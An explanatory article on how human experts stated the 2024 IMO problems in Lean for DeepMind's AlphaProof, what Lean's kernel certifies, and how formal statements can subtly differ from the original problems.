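# Who wrote the formal problems for AlphaProof at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and what the proof checker certified

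## The 2024 result and the steps that produced it

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly mathematics contest for school students, first held in 1959. Each country sends a team of up to six. Contestants try to solve six problems over two days, three each day, with four and a half hours per day. A complete solution earns seven points, so a perfect score is 42. The 2024 contest took place in Bath, England, and its papers are dated 16 and 17 July (International Mathematical Olympiad, 2024).

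On 25 July Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that two of its systems had together solved four of the six problems. AlphaProof, a program that searches for proofs in the formal language Lean, proved Problems 1, 2 and 6 (P1, P2 and P6). AlphaGeometry 2, a program for olympiad geometry, solved P4. Neither solved P3 or P5. Each of the four solutions received full marks, for a total of 28 points. Gold medals began at 29, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), and 58 of the 609 contestants reached that score. Only five contestants solved P6, the hardest problem of the year.

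The systems' score was equivalent to a medal, but they did not sit the contest under its rules. AlphaGeometry 2 solved P4 in 19 seconds once it had the problem in formal notation, but the other solutions took up to three days. Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year’s Math Olympiad* (2024) reported that some problems took more than 60 hours, while students had nine hours for all six. It quoted the mathematician Timothy Gowers, one of the two judges of DeepMind's solutions, as saying that the students would have scored higher with that much time. The extra time weakens the comparison with students, but it has no bearing on whether the proofs are correct or how the work was divided between human experts, language models, AlphaProof and a proof checker.

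### The six problems

In P1 contestants had to find every real number α such that, for each positive integer n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n. Here ⌊z⌋ is the floor of z, the greatest integer not exceeding z, so that ⌊2.9⌋ = 2 and ⌊−π⌋ = −4. The answer is the even integers. One direction is quick: if α = 2m for an integer m, the sum equals mn(n + 1), which n divides. For the other direction there is a short argument by Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, a compilation of solutions to the contest. An odd integer fails at n = 2, because α + 2α = 3α is odd. If α is not an integer, note that adding 2 to it changes the sum by n(n + 1), a multiple of n, so it is enough to look at values between −1 and 1. Take 0 < α < 1 and let m be the smallest integer with mα ≥ 1. The first m − 1 floors are 0 and the last is 1, so the sum is 1, and m (which is at least 2) does not divide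 it. Negative values fail in much the same way.

The task in P2 is to find all pairs (a, b) of positive integers for which the sequence gcd(aⁿ + b, bⁿ + a), where gcd is the greatest common divisor and n = 1, 2, 3, …, eventually becomes constant. The only such pair is (1, 1), for which every term is gcd(2, 2) = 2. With (1, 2), the terms alternate between 3 and 1. One proof in the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Problems with Solutions* (2024) uses the number ab + 1, which divides both aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a for infinitely many n. If the sequence eventually becomes constant, ab + 1 must therefore divide that constant. There are also arbitrarily large n for which aⁿ and bⁿ both leave remainder 1 on division by ab + 1. Once the sequence is constant, ab + 1 divides aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a for those n too, so it must divide both b + 1 and a + 1. For positive integers, this is possible only if a =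 b = 1.

P6 is about functions f that take rational numbers to rational numbers. Call f aquaesulian if, for every pair of rationals x and y, at least one of these equations holds:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y  or  f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

Contestants had to show that there is an integer c such that, for every aquaesulian function f, the expression f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values as r varies, and then find the smallest such c. For the aquaesulian function f(x) = x, the expression is always 0. The function f(x) = ⌊x⌋ − {x}, where {x} = x − ⌊x⌋ is the fractional part of x, is also aquaesulian, but its expression is 0 when r is an integer and −2 otherwise, so c is at least 2. The official answer is c = 2, which requires a proof that no aquaesulian function produces more than two values.

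The other three problems need only a line each:

- P3: in a sequence where, from some point on, each term is the number of times the previous term has appeared so far, prove that the odd-numbered terms or the even-numbered terms eventually repeat in a cycle.
- P4: prove that two angles in a figure built on a triangle and its inscribed circle add up to 180°.
- P5: find the least number of attempts with which a snail can be sure of crossing a board of 2024 rows and 2023 columns that hides 2022 monsters (the answer is 3).

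P3 and P4 require only a proof. In P1, P2, P5 and P6 the solver must find an answer and then prove it correct, which makes it harder to decide what a formal version should contain.

### Lean, and the difference between a statement and its proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check.

```lean
theorem swap_and (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
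  sorry
```

The first line is the formal statement. It introduces two propositions, P and Q, and after the colon comes the claim: if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. The proof belongs after `:= by`, and here there is none. The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing piece; Lean reads the file, finds the statement well formed and warns that the proof is incomplete. Formalizing a problem means writing this much and no more. A finished version looks like this:

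```lean
theorem swap_and (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The two new lines are tactics, small programs that move a proof forward a step at a time. The tactic `intro h` assumes that P and Q hold, names that assumption h, and leaves "Q and P" to prove. The tactic `exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩` then proves this by giving the second half of h followed by the first. Lean builds a proof term from these steps, which is a data structure that encodes the whole argument. The kernel, a small part of Lean, then checks whether the term proves the exact formal statement above the tactics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's *Nature* paper on AlphaProof, uses the same theorem to explain the two ways of writing a proof, by tactics or directly as a term.

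Suppose somebody meant to state the swap, `P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P`, but typed `P ∧ Q → P ∧ Q`. That statement has an even shorter proof, and the kernel would correctly accept it, because the kernel checks only the Lean text. A reader who understands the text and knows what the writer meant has to judge whether the two match.

Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library of definitions and proved theorems, supplies what olympiad problems need beyond Lean itself, including the real numbers, the floor function, divisibility and finite sums. With these, P1 can be stated in a few lines. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems and was the other judge of DeepMind's solutions, wrote one such version. A public catalogue of formalized problems imported it from Mathlib's archive. The catalogue's page, *International Mathematical Olympiad 2024, Problem 1*, has the word `sorry`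 in place of both the set of solutions and the proof. Where Mathlib has gaps, even stating a problem can be impractical. At the time it lacked much of the vocabulary of olympiad geometry, including incircles, which is why DeepMind gave P4 to AlphaGeometry 2.

### Who or what did each step

Training AlphaProof before the contest required far more formal statements than people had ever written in Lean. DeepMind therefore fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's language model, to translate problems from ordinary language. Over the course of the project, the model turned about one million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove these statements.

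AlphaProof is built around a neural network of 3 billion parameters, which takes the current state of a proof, suggests tactics to try, and estimates how many steps remain. A search program runs the tactics in Lean and spends most of its effort on the branches that look promising, a design adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for Go, chess and shogi. The network then trains on every proof or disproof that Lean verifies. To disprove a statement, the system tries to prove its negation. Before this training on verified results, DeepMind trained the network on code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 examples of single proof steps from the human-written proofs in Mathlib. Hubert and colleagues report that DeepMind halted the main training and froze the system's settings before the organisers released the 2024 problems.

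What happened next, for the problems that went to AlphaProof, was this.

| Step | Who or what did it | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Formalization | Human experts in Lean | Formal statements, with a gap where an answer was needed |
| Candidate answers | The public Gemini 1.5 Pro model, with Python | Hundreds of proposals, including the right answer for P1, P2, P5 and P6 |
| Refutation | AlphaProof | Disproofs of nearly all the wrong candidates for P1 and P2, but of few for P6 |
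| Proof | AlphaProof, with test-time reinforcement learning | Lean proofs of P1, P2 and P6 |
| Kernel check | Lean's kernel | Confirmation that each proof proves its formal statement |
| Marking | Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers | Seven points for each of the three problems |

The table needs separate rows for answers and proofs because a correct answer did not always lead to a proof. For P5, Gemini's proposals included the correct number of attempts, but AlphaProof found no proof, and the problem added nothing to the score. AlphaProof also failed to prove P3, which had no separate answer to guess.

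Test-time reinforcement learning, in the fourth row, means AlphaProof kept training while it attempted the problems. For each target problem, a generator produced hundreds of thousands of variants in Lean (simpler cases, generalizations, possible intermediate steps). AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these along with the target and learned from every success. P1, P2 and P6 each took two to three days of this training.

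The proofs that DeepMind published for these three problems also contain explanatory comments, which Lean experts added to help the public follow the argument. Eric Wieser, one of AlphaProof's developers, said this on the day of the announcement, after a reader on the Lean community's forum asked whether the AI had written the comments too (Wieser, 2024, *IMO results from Google DeepMind*).

Gemini was used in three ways. Before the contest, the fine-tuned copy translated training problems. The public Gemini 1.5 Pro model, prompted with hand-written examples, proposed answers to the contest problems. Gemini also wrote variants for test-time reinforcement learning, prompted with examples from a collection of 791 pairs of a problem and a variant. People, not Gemini, wrote the contest statements that AlphaProof had to prove, and AlphaProof's own network chose the tactics in the search.

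Some of the confusion comes from the announcements. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that "AlphaProof generates solution candidates" and then proves or disproves them, but the later paper credits Gemini with the guessing. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release for that paper, mentions the 80 million machine-translated training statements and, two sentences later, the contest, but not that people had formalized the contest problems. A reader could easily conclude that a machine had translated those too.

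### What was public, and when

In one sentence of its July 2024 blog post, Google DeepMind disclosed that people had manually translated the problems into formal language before the systems began. That sentence appears in a copy of the post from October 2024, so it predates the note DeepMind added to the page in November 2025. DeepMind also named the two judges in the post but gave few technical details. When someone on the forum asked what counts as one step of the proof search, Wieser replied that this was probably among the details DeepMind would release later.

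DeepMind set out the protocol only in the *Nature* paper of 12 November 2025, more than fifteen months after the announcement. The paper describes the freeze before the contest, the formalization by experts, the number of candidate answers and the share that AlphaProof refuted, and the order of checking and marking. It is the only detailed source for most of these steps, and it was written by the people who built the system. Outsiders can still check some of it. The contest organisers published the problems and the official answers, and DeepMind published the three proofs with the formal statements they prove, so anyone with Lean can rerun the kernel on the proofs and compare each statement with the wording that the contestants received.

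## How people wrote the contest problems in Lean

DeepMind settled its procedure for the 2024 contest in advance and froze AlphaProof's main training and settings, so nobody could tune the system to problems they had already read. Hubert and colleagues report that Lean experts began translating five of the six problems as soon as they were released. DeepMind chose human translation after consulting the two judges. It also tested its translation model on the problems, but only as a side experiment.

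The freeze applied to the system but not to the translators, who had to read each problem before they could state it in Lean. The translators were also working with Google DeepMind, whose program would attempt the proofs. The company named nine people as Lean experts but did not say who wrote which statement. A proof shows less if the formal statement is easier than the original problem, so it matters how closely the statements follow the contest paper. Google DeepMind (2025) later wrote that the 2024 systems had required experts to translate the problems into languages such as Lean and to translate the proofs back. Its 2025 entry, a version of Gemini, worked in ordinary language throughout.

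The experts left out P4 because of the gap in Mathlib's geometry, which Myers had also run into on his own. Shortly before the contest, he wrote Lean versions of problems from the shortlist, the longer list from which the final six are chosen. He omitted geometry because too many definitions were missing at the time, as Myers (2025) explained in *IMO 2024 shortlist statments* when he published them. Mathlib has since gained the definitions needed to state P4. Myers's *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, a guide to stating olympiad problems, includes a later list of what Mathlib still needs, and P4 is among the problems that need nothing new.

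### The statements of P1, P2 and P6

On the day of the announcement, the mathematician Floris van Doorn posted a formal version of P1 on the Lean forum and asked whether AlphaProof had received something like it. Wieser replied that it had, with some safeguards on the blank left for the answer. This is van Doorn's version, except that k here stands for his i:

```lean
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
    {(α : ℝ) | ∀ (n : ℕ), 0 < n →
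      (n : ℤ) ∣ (∑ k in Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊k * α⌋)}
    = _ := by
  sorry
```

The expression in braces is the set of all α that satisfy the condition, and the underscore is the gap. The theorem claims that the two sets are equal, so a proof has to show both that every α in the answer works and that no other α does. The condition itself follows the English phrase by phrase:

- `(α : ℝ)` makes α a real number.
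- `∀ (n : ℕ), 0 < n →` means "for every positive integer n". Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, so positivity needs a condition of its own.
- `(n : ℤ) ∣` means "n divides". The floors can be negative, so their sum is an integer (ℤ), and Lean has to treat n as an integer too before it can ask whether one divides the other.
- `∑ k in Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊k * α⌋` is the sum of the floors of kα as k runs from 1 to n, with both ends included.

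Removing the condition `0 < n` would not change the set, because at n = 0 the sum has no terms and equals 0, and 0 counts as a multiple of 0. The divisibility sign matters much more. If the translator had written instead that the sum divided by n is an integer, every real number would have been in the set, because Lean rounds the result to an integer when it divides one integer by another.

Myers wrote an equivalent version of P1. He used the same condition but stated, for each α, that α belongs to the solution set if and only if the condition holds.

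In P2 the translator has to express "eventually constant". On the contest paper, a pair (a, b) of positive integers qualifies if there are positive integers g and N such that gcd(aⁿ + b, bⁿ + a) = g for all n ≥ N. A direct version of this condition, written for illustration and not taken from DeepMind's file, is:

```lean
0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ ∃ g N : ℕ, 0 < g ∧ 0 < N ∧
  ∀ n : ℕ, N ≤ n → Nat.gcd (a ^ n + b) (b ^ n + a) = g
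```

This time the statement needs the condition that a and b are positive. Without `0 < a`, the pair (0, 5) would qualify, because for every n ≥ 1 the two numbers are 5 and 5ⁿ, whose greatest common divisor is 5. The claim that (1, 1) is the only solution would be false. The conditions `0 < g` and `0 < N` change nothing, because the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers is always positive, and if some N works, so does any larger one. Myers would keep both conditions anyway, on the principle that a formal statement should reflect everything in the original, including what contestants would find too obvious to write down.

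The order of the quantifiers, "there exists" (∃) and "for all" (∀), also matters. The statement introduces g before n, so one value of g must work for every large n. If g came after n, each n could have its own g, and every pair of positive integers would qualify. Mathlib also has a definition of "eventually" that uses objects called filters. Myers recommends plain inequalities like those above instead, partly because Mathlib's simplification tools turn the filter version into inequalities anyway.

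P6 is the most intricate of the three. Besides the new word "aquaesulian", the translator has to express two phrases from the contest paper, which Chen reproduces: "at most c different rational numbers", about the values of f(r) + f(−r), and "smallest possible value of c". DeepMind published the statement below with its proof, except that u and v here stand for its x and y, and q for its r:

```lean
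theorem imo_2024_p6
    (IsAquaesulian : (ℚ → ℚ) → Prop)
    (IsAquaesulian_def : ∀ f, IsAquaesulian f ↔
      ∀ u v, f (u + f v) = f u + v ∨ f (f u + v) = u + f v) :
    IsLeast {(c : ℤ) | ∀ f, IsAquaesulian f →
      {(f q + f (-q)) | (q : ℚ)}.Finite ∧
      {(f q + f (-q)) | (q : ℚ)}.ncard ≤ c} 2
```

The 2 at the end is the answer, which the experts had left blank. Everything before the last colon outside brackets is an assumption. These assumptions introduce a property, `IsAquaesulian`, that a function from rationals to rationals has exactly when, for every u and v, one of the two equations holds. The symbol ∨ means an inclusive "or", which matches "at least one of these equations".

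The conclusion begins with `IsLeast`. To prove that 2 is the least element of a set, a solver has to prove that 2 is in the set and that nothing smaller is. Here the set contains the integers c that work as a bound for every aquaesulian function. Proving that 2 is in the set completes the contestants' first task, which was to show that a suitable c exists. To rule out anything smaller, the solver needs an aquaesulian function that produces two different values, such as ⌊x⌋ − {x}.

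The last two lines express "at most c different rational numbers". For a given f, the inner braces form the set of all values of f(q) + f(−q), and `ncard` gives the number of elements in it. A set holds each element only once, so repeated values do not add to the count. Lean functions must return something for every input, and `ncard` returns a natural number, so it needs a natural number for infinite sets too, and Mathlib uses 0. This is a junk value, an arbitrary result in a case where ordinary mathematics would leave the operation undefined or give a different kind of answer.

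That is why the statement contains `.Finite` as a separate requirement. Without it, an aquaesulian function whose expression took infinitely many values would have a count of 0, which is below any positive bound. A solver could then have ignored such functions, although a large part of the contestants' task was to show that there are none. With the requirement, the solver has to prove that the set of values is finite and has at most c elements.

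Myers would avoid `ncard` in a case like this, and he gives P6 as his example. He recommends Mathlib's cardinal numbers, which include infinite sizes. The size of an infinite set is then greater than c, so a single inequality replaces DeepMind's two clauses. Both versions require the same proof, but DeepMind's relied on someone remembering to add the extra clause.

### Types, indices and junk values

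A translator has to choose types even for an easy problem. A positive integer can be written as ℕ with a separate condition `0 < n`, or as ℕ+, which contains only the positive integers. Myers prefers the first, because Mathlib has more theorems about ℕ, ℤ, ℚ and ℝ than about restricted types, and a solver can use those theorems directly.

Myers makes an exception for the inputs of a function. Suppose a problem asks for all functions on the positive real numbers with some property. If the translator lets the function take any real number, its values at 0 and at negative numbers can be anything, so each solution becomes infinitely many that differ only at inputs outside the problem. In that case Myers would use the type of positive reals. This difficulty doesn't arise in P6, because its functions take every rational number as input.

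Olympiad problems usually number the terms of a sequence from 1, but Lean users count from 0, and Myers follows the Lean convention. An expression containing i times the i-th term therefore becomes `(i + 1) * a i`. In P3, each term after the N-th is the number of times the previous term has appeared so far. The first such term is number N + 1 on the contest paper but `a N` in Lean, so the condition has to start at index N. A translator who copied "n > N" would skip that term.

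P3 also involves subtraction, since the term before `a n` is `a (n - 1)`. Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers cannot return −1, so it gives 0 − 1 the junk value 0. This does not affect P3, because N is positive and so n is at least 1 wherever the condition applies. Division and square roots need the same care, because Lean also returns 0 for division by zero and for the square root of a negative real number.

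Myers's rule is that a formal statement should not require anyone to prove something about junk values. If a problem assumes something about 1/x, the translator adds the unspoken assumption that x ≠ 0. If 1/x occurs in the conclusion, the solver has to prove x ≠ 0 as well. Myers does not insist on this where the result is plainly right. For example, n(n − 1)/2 is acceptable on the natural numbers because the product is 0 at n = 0, even though the subtraction returns a junk value there.

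Anyone writing a problem in Lean must also decide how literally to translate it. The paper for P1 includes a definition of the floor function for contestants who have not met it. Myers would use Mathlib's floor function instead of copying the definition into Lean, and the version that van Doorn posted does so too. The solver can then use everything Mathlib already contains about floors. Myers acknowledges a tension between staying close to the original and writing Lean that is convenient to work with. He expects a formal version to depart from the English more than a translation into another human language normally would.

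### Where to put the definitions

The word "aquaesulian" exists only in P6, so Mathlib has no definition of it. DeepMind's experts brought it in as an assumption of the theorem. They could instead have written a separate definition above the theorem:

```lean
def Aquaesulian (f : ℚ → ℚ) : Prop :=
  ∀ u v, f (u + f v) = f u + v ∨ f (f u + v) = u + f v
```

Describing the property in P6 with an assumption instead of a definition makes no logical difference, because DeepMind's theorem covers any property that holds for exactly the functions satisfying the equations, and there is only one such property. In general, though, a translator can mistakenly write assumptions that contradict each other. No object then satisfies them all, and the theorem is true whatever its conclusion. A definition cannot cause this, because it only names something.

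After the contest, DeepMind kept writing local definitions as assumptions. The notes to Google's *The formal-imo benchmark*, a public collection of past olympiad problems in Lean, show this style and the alternative, and describe both as reasonable. The collection uses assumptions "for now" because this is closest to miniF2F, an older set of formal competition problems that researchers commonly use to test provers.

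Myers thinks challenges for AI should not state problems this way. He describes the local definitions in AlphaProof's problems as "artificially converted into hypotheses", so the system did not have to deal with anything outside a single theorem. People who use Lean for their own work write files with many definitions that refer to one another, and a prover that can handle only one self-contained theorem would be of limited use to them. His objection is to the format and to what success in it shows about practical usefulness. It gives no reason to doubt that the P6 statement is correct.

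However, Myers's conventions call for a separate definition only when the problem itself introduces the term or when the formal statement would otherwise have to repeat the same condition. Standard concepts belong in Mathlib. His early work does not always follow these conventions. The Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q1*, the version of P1 in Mathlib's archive, gives the condition on α a separate name although the problem has no word for it. Myers explains that someone who is also writing the proof often wants such a name because many of the intermediate results refer to the condition.

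Myers also objects to having each competitor write its own statements. When he announced his conventions in January 2025, he argued in *Suggested formalization conventions* (Myers, 2025) that all entrants in a given year should preferably work from the same Lean version of the problems. Students who share a language normally get a single version of the exam, and a company that writes its own could favour, even unintentionally, the style its system handles best. DeepMind wrote its own statements in 2024, when there were no public conventions to follow, and its system had trained on statements from its own translation model.

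Outsiders can at least compare DeepMind's versions with Myers's. Myers had stated and proved P1 and P6 in Lean before the contest, while he chaired the committee that selected the problems, and he wrote his proof of P2 during the contest. Wieser believed that Myers had done this without looking at DeepMind's solutions. Where two versions are worded differently, a Lean user can prove that one implies the other. Myers expected such proofs to be fairly easy.

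### The snail problem

P5 was much harder to state in Lean than the others. Hubert and colleagues report that the experts' first attempts failed and that they had not successfully formalized the problem by the end of the first day.

In the problem, a snail named Turbo moves on a board with 2024 rows and 2023 columns. Monsters are hidden in 2022 cells, one in every row except the first and last, and no column contains more than one. Turbo starts each attempt in any cell of the first row and moves between cells that share a side. If he meets a monster, the attempt ends and he goes back to the first row, but the monsters stay where they are and he remembers what he has found. He wins when he reaches the last row. Contestants have to find the smallest n for which Turbo can guarantee a win within n attempts, wherever the monsters are.

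Mathlib already had every concept needed to state P1. For P5, the translator has to define most of the setting, including the cells, the permitted arrangements of monsters, the paths, and the point at which a monster cuts a path short. The translator can then define a strategy, but a natural-looking statement can be badly wrong. For example, it might say that for every arrangement of monsters there is a way for Turbo to reach the last row within n attempts. The 2022 monsters all stand in different columns, so one of the 2023 columns is always empty. For each arrangement, a path straight down the empty column reaches the last row on the first attempt, so the smallest n is 1.

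The correct answer is 3, because Turbo does not know which column is empty. The statement has to introduce the strategy before the arrangement, so that one strategy must work for every arrangement, much as one g must work for every large n in P2. Even then, if the definition allows a strategy to depend on the arrangement, "go down the empty column" is a legitimate strategy and the answer is 1 again.

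One solution is to define a strategy as a function that takes the list of cells where earlier attempts ended and returns the path for the next attempt. Turbo needs no other information, because he can work out his earlier paths from the strategy itself. He can plan each path in full before he starts, because only meeting a monster would change the plan, and that ends the attempt.

Myers warns of this danger in his advice on games, where he says that a strategy must depend only on what the player is entitled to know. Mathlib's theory of games is for two players who can see everything and take turns until one of them has no move. That doesn't fit a lone snail facing hidden monsters, so Myers recommends purpose-built definitions for every olympiad game. He allows a strategy to include moves for situations that could never arise if the player followed it, because excluding them would make the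 definition awkward to use.

A statement of this kind would be cumbersome in DeepMind's preferred format, because each new notion has to enter the theorem as a variable, with an assumption that defines it. Hubert and colleagues do not say whether this contributed to the experts' trouble. Combinatorics is difficult to formalize in any format, and in the forum discussion of July 2024 one of the project's Lean experts remarked that combinatorics problems and their solutions are very hard for humans to formalize as well.

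The experts eventually wrote formal versions of P3 and P5, but DeepMind published neither with its three proofs. When a reader asked about them in September, Wieser replied that they existed and that he doubted they offered anything beyond the versions other people had written. David Renshaw had already stated P3 for Compfiles, the public catalogue of formalized problems. The day after Wieser's reply, Myers posted his own version of P5 on the same thread. He had earlier warned that P5 was the kind of problem that is easy to misstate, and he had not yet tested his version by proving it.

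A proof that follows a known solution is a good test of a formal statement. If Myers had got the strategy wrong in either of the ways described above, the smallest n would have been 1, and he could not have proved that it is 3. In November 2024 he submitted a complete Lean proof of P5 to Mathlib. It was longer than any olympiad solution then in Mathlib's archive or in Compfiles. He found no mistakes in the statement he had posted, and changed it only for style and convenience. At the beginning of December he submitted an even longer proof, of P3.

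## When a formal statement differs from the problem

Lean accepted Myers's version of P5 months before he had a proof to test it with. Lean accepts any well-formed statement, meaning one in which every name has a definition and every operation receives inputs of a type it can handle. It does not check whether the statement matches the problem on the contest paper. A statement that matches the problem exactly is faithful, and one that Lean accepts but that does not match is a misformalization.

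Whether a formal statement is faithful to the problem is separate from whether it is true. "The solutions to P1 are the odd integers" can be translated faithfully into Lean, but it is false. If the Lean version of P1 uses integer division in place of divisibility, it is a true theorem that every real number is a solution, but that theorem is not faithful to P1. A statement is provable if a proof of it exists, which is settled once the kernel accepts one. Some true statements have no proof in a given system, but olympiad problems come with human solutions, so the difference between true and provable hardly matters for them.

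A mistake in formalizing a problem can make it false, harder or easier. People usually notice a false statement, because nobody can prove it and a good prover may refute it. An easier statement causes more trouble for anyone testing an AI system, because the system produces a valid proof and gets a higher score.

### Where translations go wrong

Contradictory assumptions make a theorem true whatever its conclusion, as in this example:

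```lean
theorem anything (n : ℕ) (h : n < 3) (h' : 5 < n) : n = 1000 := by
  omega
```

No number is both less than 3 and greater than 5. The tactic `omega`, which handles simple arithmetic with whole numbers, finds the contradiction, and Lean accepts the theorem.

A contradiction like this can hide in a minus sign. Myers recalls that an AI attempt at Problem 6 of the 2001 Olympiad ran into a faulty statement in miniF2F, which used Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers. The problem gives integers a > b > c > d > 0 such that

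ac + bd = (b + d + a − c)(b + d − a + c)

and asks for a proof that ab + cd is not prime. The numbers 21, 18, 14 and 1 satisfy the equation, since both sides equal 312. Moving one term across turns the equation into

(b + d + a − c)(b + d − a) = −(b − c)(c − d).

The right-hand side is negative and the first factor on the left is positive, so b + d − a has to be negative.

*KIAS_Horizon* (2026), a short Lean file by the GitHub user seewoo5, states the problem with a, b, c and d as natural numbers. Lean therefore evaluates b + d − a as 0 whenever it would be negative. With this change, no numbers satisfy the assumptions, so the theorem is vacuously true. The proof in the file begins by reducing the task to refuting the equation, and the same contradiction would also prove that ab + cd is prime. Trying 21, 18, 14 and 1 would have revealed the fault, because the right-hand side comes to 26 ×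 14 = 364 in Lean instead of 26 × 12 = 312.

Truncated subtraction is sometimes harmless. Myers accepts a < b − c on the natural numbers, because when c exceeds b the inequality is false in ordinary arithmetic and also in Lean, where it becomes a < 0. The reverse inequality, b − c < a, is less safe. If a is 0 and c exceeds b, it is true in ordinary arithmetic but false in Lean, where it becomes 0 < 0. Other junk values give stranger results. In Lean, `{p : ℕ | p.Prime}.ncard ≤ 5` is a theorem, because there are infinitely many primes and `ncard` is 0 for an infinite set.

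Translators can also miss conditions that the original problem leaves unstated. An angle XYZ makes sense only if X and Z both differ from Y, so Myers's conventions require the translator to add this condition. Mathlib gives the number 0 an empty list of digits, so a problem about numbers whose digits are all 7 would include 0 unless the statement excludes it. Omitting an assumption makes a theorem cover more cases, so it may be false, while omitting part of the conclusion leaves the solver less to prove.

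Myers notes that some benchmark problems ask for only one direction of an "if and only if". For P1, one such version would say that if α is an even integer, the divisibility condition holds. The proof takes one line, since the sum is mn(n + 1) when α = 2m, and the solver never has to rule out other values of α. The error is even worse if the solver has to fill in the answer. The solver could then choose the empty set if the statement only requires every α in the answer to satisfy the condition, or the set of all real numbers if it only requires every α that satisfies the condition to be in the answer.

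A less obvious way to weaken a conclusion is to assume part of what contestants had to prove. For P6, a translator might write "let c be the smallest integer with the required property, and prove that c = 2." This assumes that a smallest such integer exists, so the solver no longer has to show that some bound works for every aquaesulian function. Myers recommends `IsLeast`, the form DeepMind used, which avoids this mistake.

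### Small changes to P1, P2 and P6

In P1, dropping the condition that n is positive changes nothing. A more interesting slip comes from the habit of counting from 0. Suppose the translator adds the floors only up to (n − 1)α, so the condition says that n divides

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊(n − 1)α⌋.

This is a different condition, but it has the same solutions. At n = 2 the sum is ⌊α⌋, so ⌊α⌋ must be even. Write α = 2m + β, where m is an integer and 0 ≤ β < 1. The 2m part contributes mn(n − 1), which n divides, so β must satisfy the condition by itself. If β > 0, Chen's argument for the original condition needs only a small change. Let k be the smallest integer with kβ ≥ 1, and take n = k + 1. The sum is again 1, which k + 1 does not divide. So β = 0 and the answer is again the even integers, which means that someone who compared only the answers would not notice the mistake.

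Leaving out positivity has a more visible effect in P2. If a translator omitted the conditions on both a and b, every pair with exactly one zero, such as (0, 5), would join (1, 1) as a solution, because gcd(b, bⁿ) = b for any positive b and n. The pair (0, 0) would still fail, but only because its greatest common divisor is 0 and g has to be positive, a condition that is redundant in the original problem. The altered statement would be false with the official answer filled in. If the answer were left blank, a solver could find the larger set and prove it correct. Lean would accept the proof, but anyone who knew the official answer would see that something was wrong.

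The dangerous mistake in P2 would be to forget N, so that the statement requires gcd(aⁿ + b, bⁿ + a) = g for every n ≥ 1 instead of for every n from some point on. The pair (1, 1) is still the only solution, so checking the answer would not reveal the mistake. But setting n = 1 now gives g = a + b, and setting n = 2 then shows that a + b divides both a² + b and b² + a. Since b and −a leave the same remainder on division by a + b, it follows that a + b divides a² − a and a² + a, and hence their difference, 2a. Since 2a is positive and less than 2(a + b), it must equal a + b, so a = b. Every term is then aⁿ + a, which is constant only if a = 1.

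This proof never mentions ab + 1, the number central to solving the real problem. *IMO 2024 N4 (P2)*, from IMOSLLean4, a collection of Lean solutions to olympiad problems, notes that all the solutions its author knew of used ab + 1. A prover given the altered statement could therefore miss the main idea of P2 and still produce a correct Lean proof with the official answer.

For P6, the corresponding omission is `.Finite`, the clause that covers functions with infinitely many values of f(r) + f(−r). Without it the answer stays 2, but the theorem no longer establishes that the number of values is finite. This would not help a solver who used the known proof. Mathlib's *IMO 2024 Q6*, which documents Myers's Lean solution, derives a contradiction from two different nonzero values of f(x) + f(−x). Each function therefore gives at most one nonzero value, or two values including 0, which rules out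 infinite sets as well as finite sets of three or more. The omission might help with a different argument. For example, a proof that began with the largest value of f(r) + f(−r) would work for finite sets, which always have a largest element, but not for every infinite one.

### Errors in public collections

Provers are usually compared on public sets of formal problems, so errors in those sets affect the scores. The corrected version of the *MiniF2F* benchmark on which DeepMind evaluated AlphaProof has many fewer misformalizations than the original, according to its description. It omits all the statements known to be false and strengthens many others to match the English problems. The description gives no number for either kind of correction, so an error rate can't be calculated from it.

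The two kinds of correction push scores in opposite directions. No prover can prove a false statement, so removing one raises the percentage that a good prover can reach. Strengthening a weak statement can only make it harder to prove. Scores on the corrected and original sets are therefore not directly comparable. The word "known" also matters, because false statements are easier to detect than weak ones. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it has a fair chance of catching a false one. When a statement is merely too easy, the proof gives no sign of the fault, and someone has to compare the statement with the English problem to find it.

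Sometimes the error is in the English text. Google took the English text in its collection of olympiad problems from several copies, and warns that these often contradict each other. Myers points out that even the Olympiad's own website has retyped, and in places paraphrased, versions of most papers from before 2006. He bases his formal versions on the wording that contestants received, and asks for scans of older papers. *International Mathematical Olympiad 2024, Problem 2*, in Compfiles, has an error of this sort. The English comment above Myers's Lean statement omits "= g", leaving an expression that "holds" with no stated value. The Lean statement includes the equation and is correct. Readers can check both against the original 2024 paper, which is public.

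### How to check a statement

The quickest check is for an expert to read the Lean text beside the original. The corrected miniF2F has an English description next to each statement to make this easier. Reading works well for finding a missing condition or a wrong quantifier, but less well when a symbol means something different in Lean than in the original. In the 2001 problem, the minus sign looks the same as it does on the contest paper, and only the types at the top of the theorem show that it stands for a different operation.

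Another method is back-translation, in which a person or a language model translates the Lean statement into ordinary language without seeing the original problem, and somebody compares the two versions. A fresh reader may notice what the first one overlooked, but is likely to write "b + d − a" for truncated subtraction and "at most c different values" for a bound on `ncard`. Both translations give the intended meaning, so comparing them with the original would not reveal the error. If the problem is famous, a model may also reproduce a version from its training data instead of translating the Lean statement.

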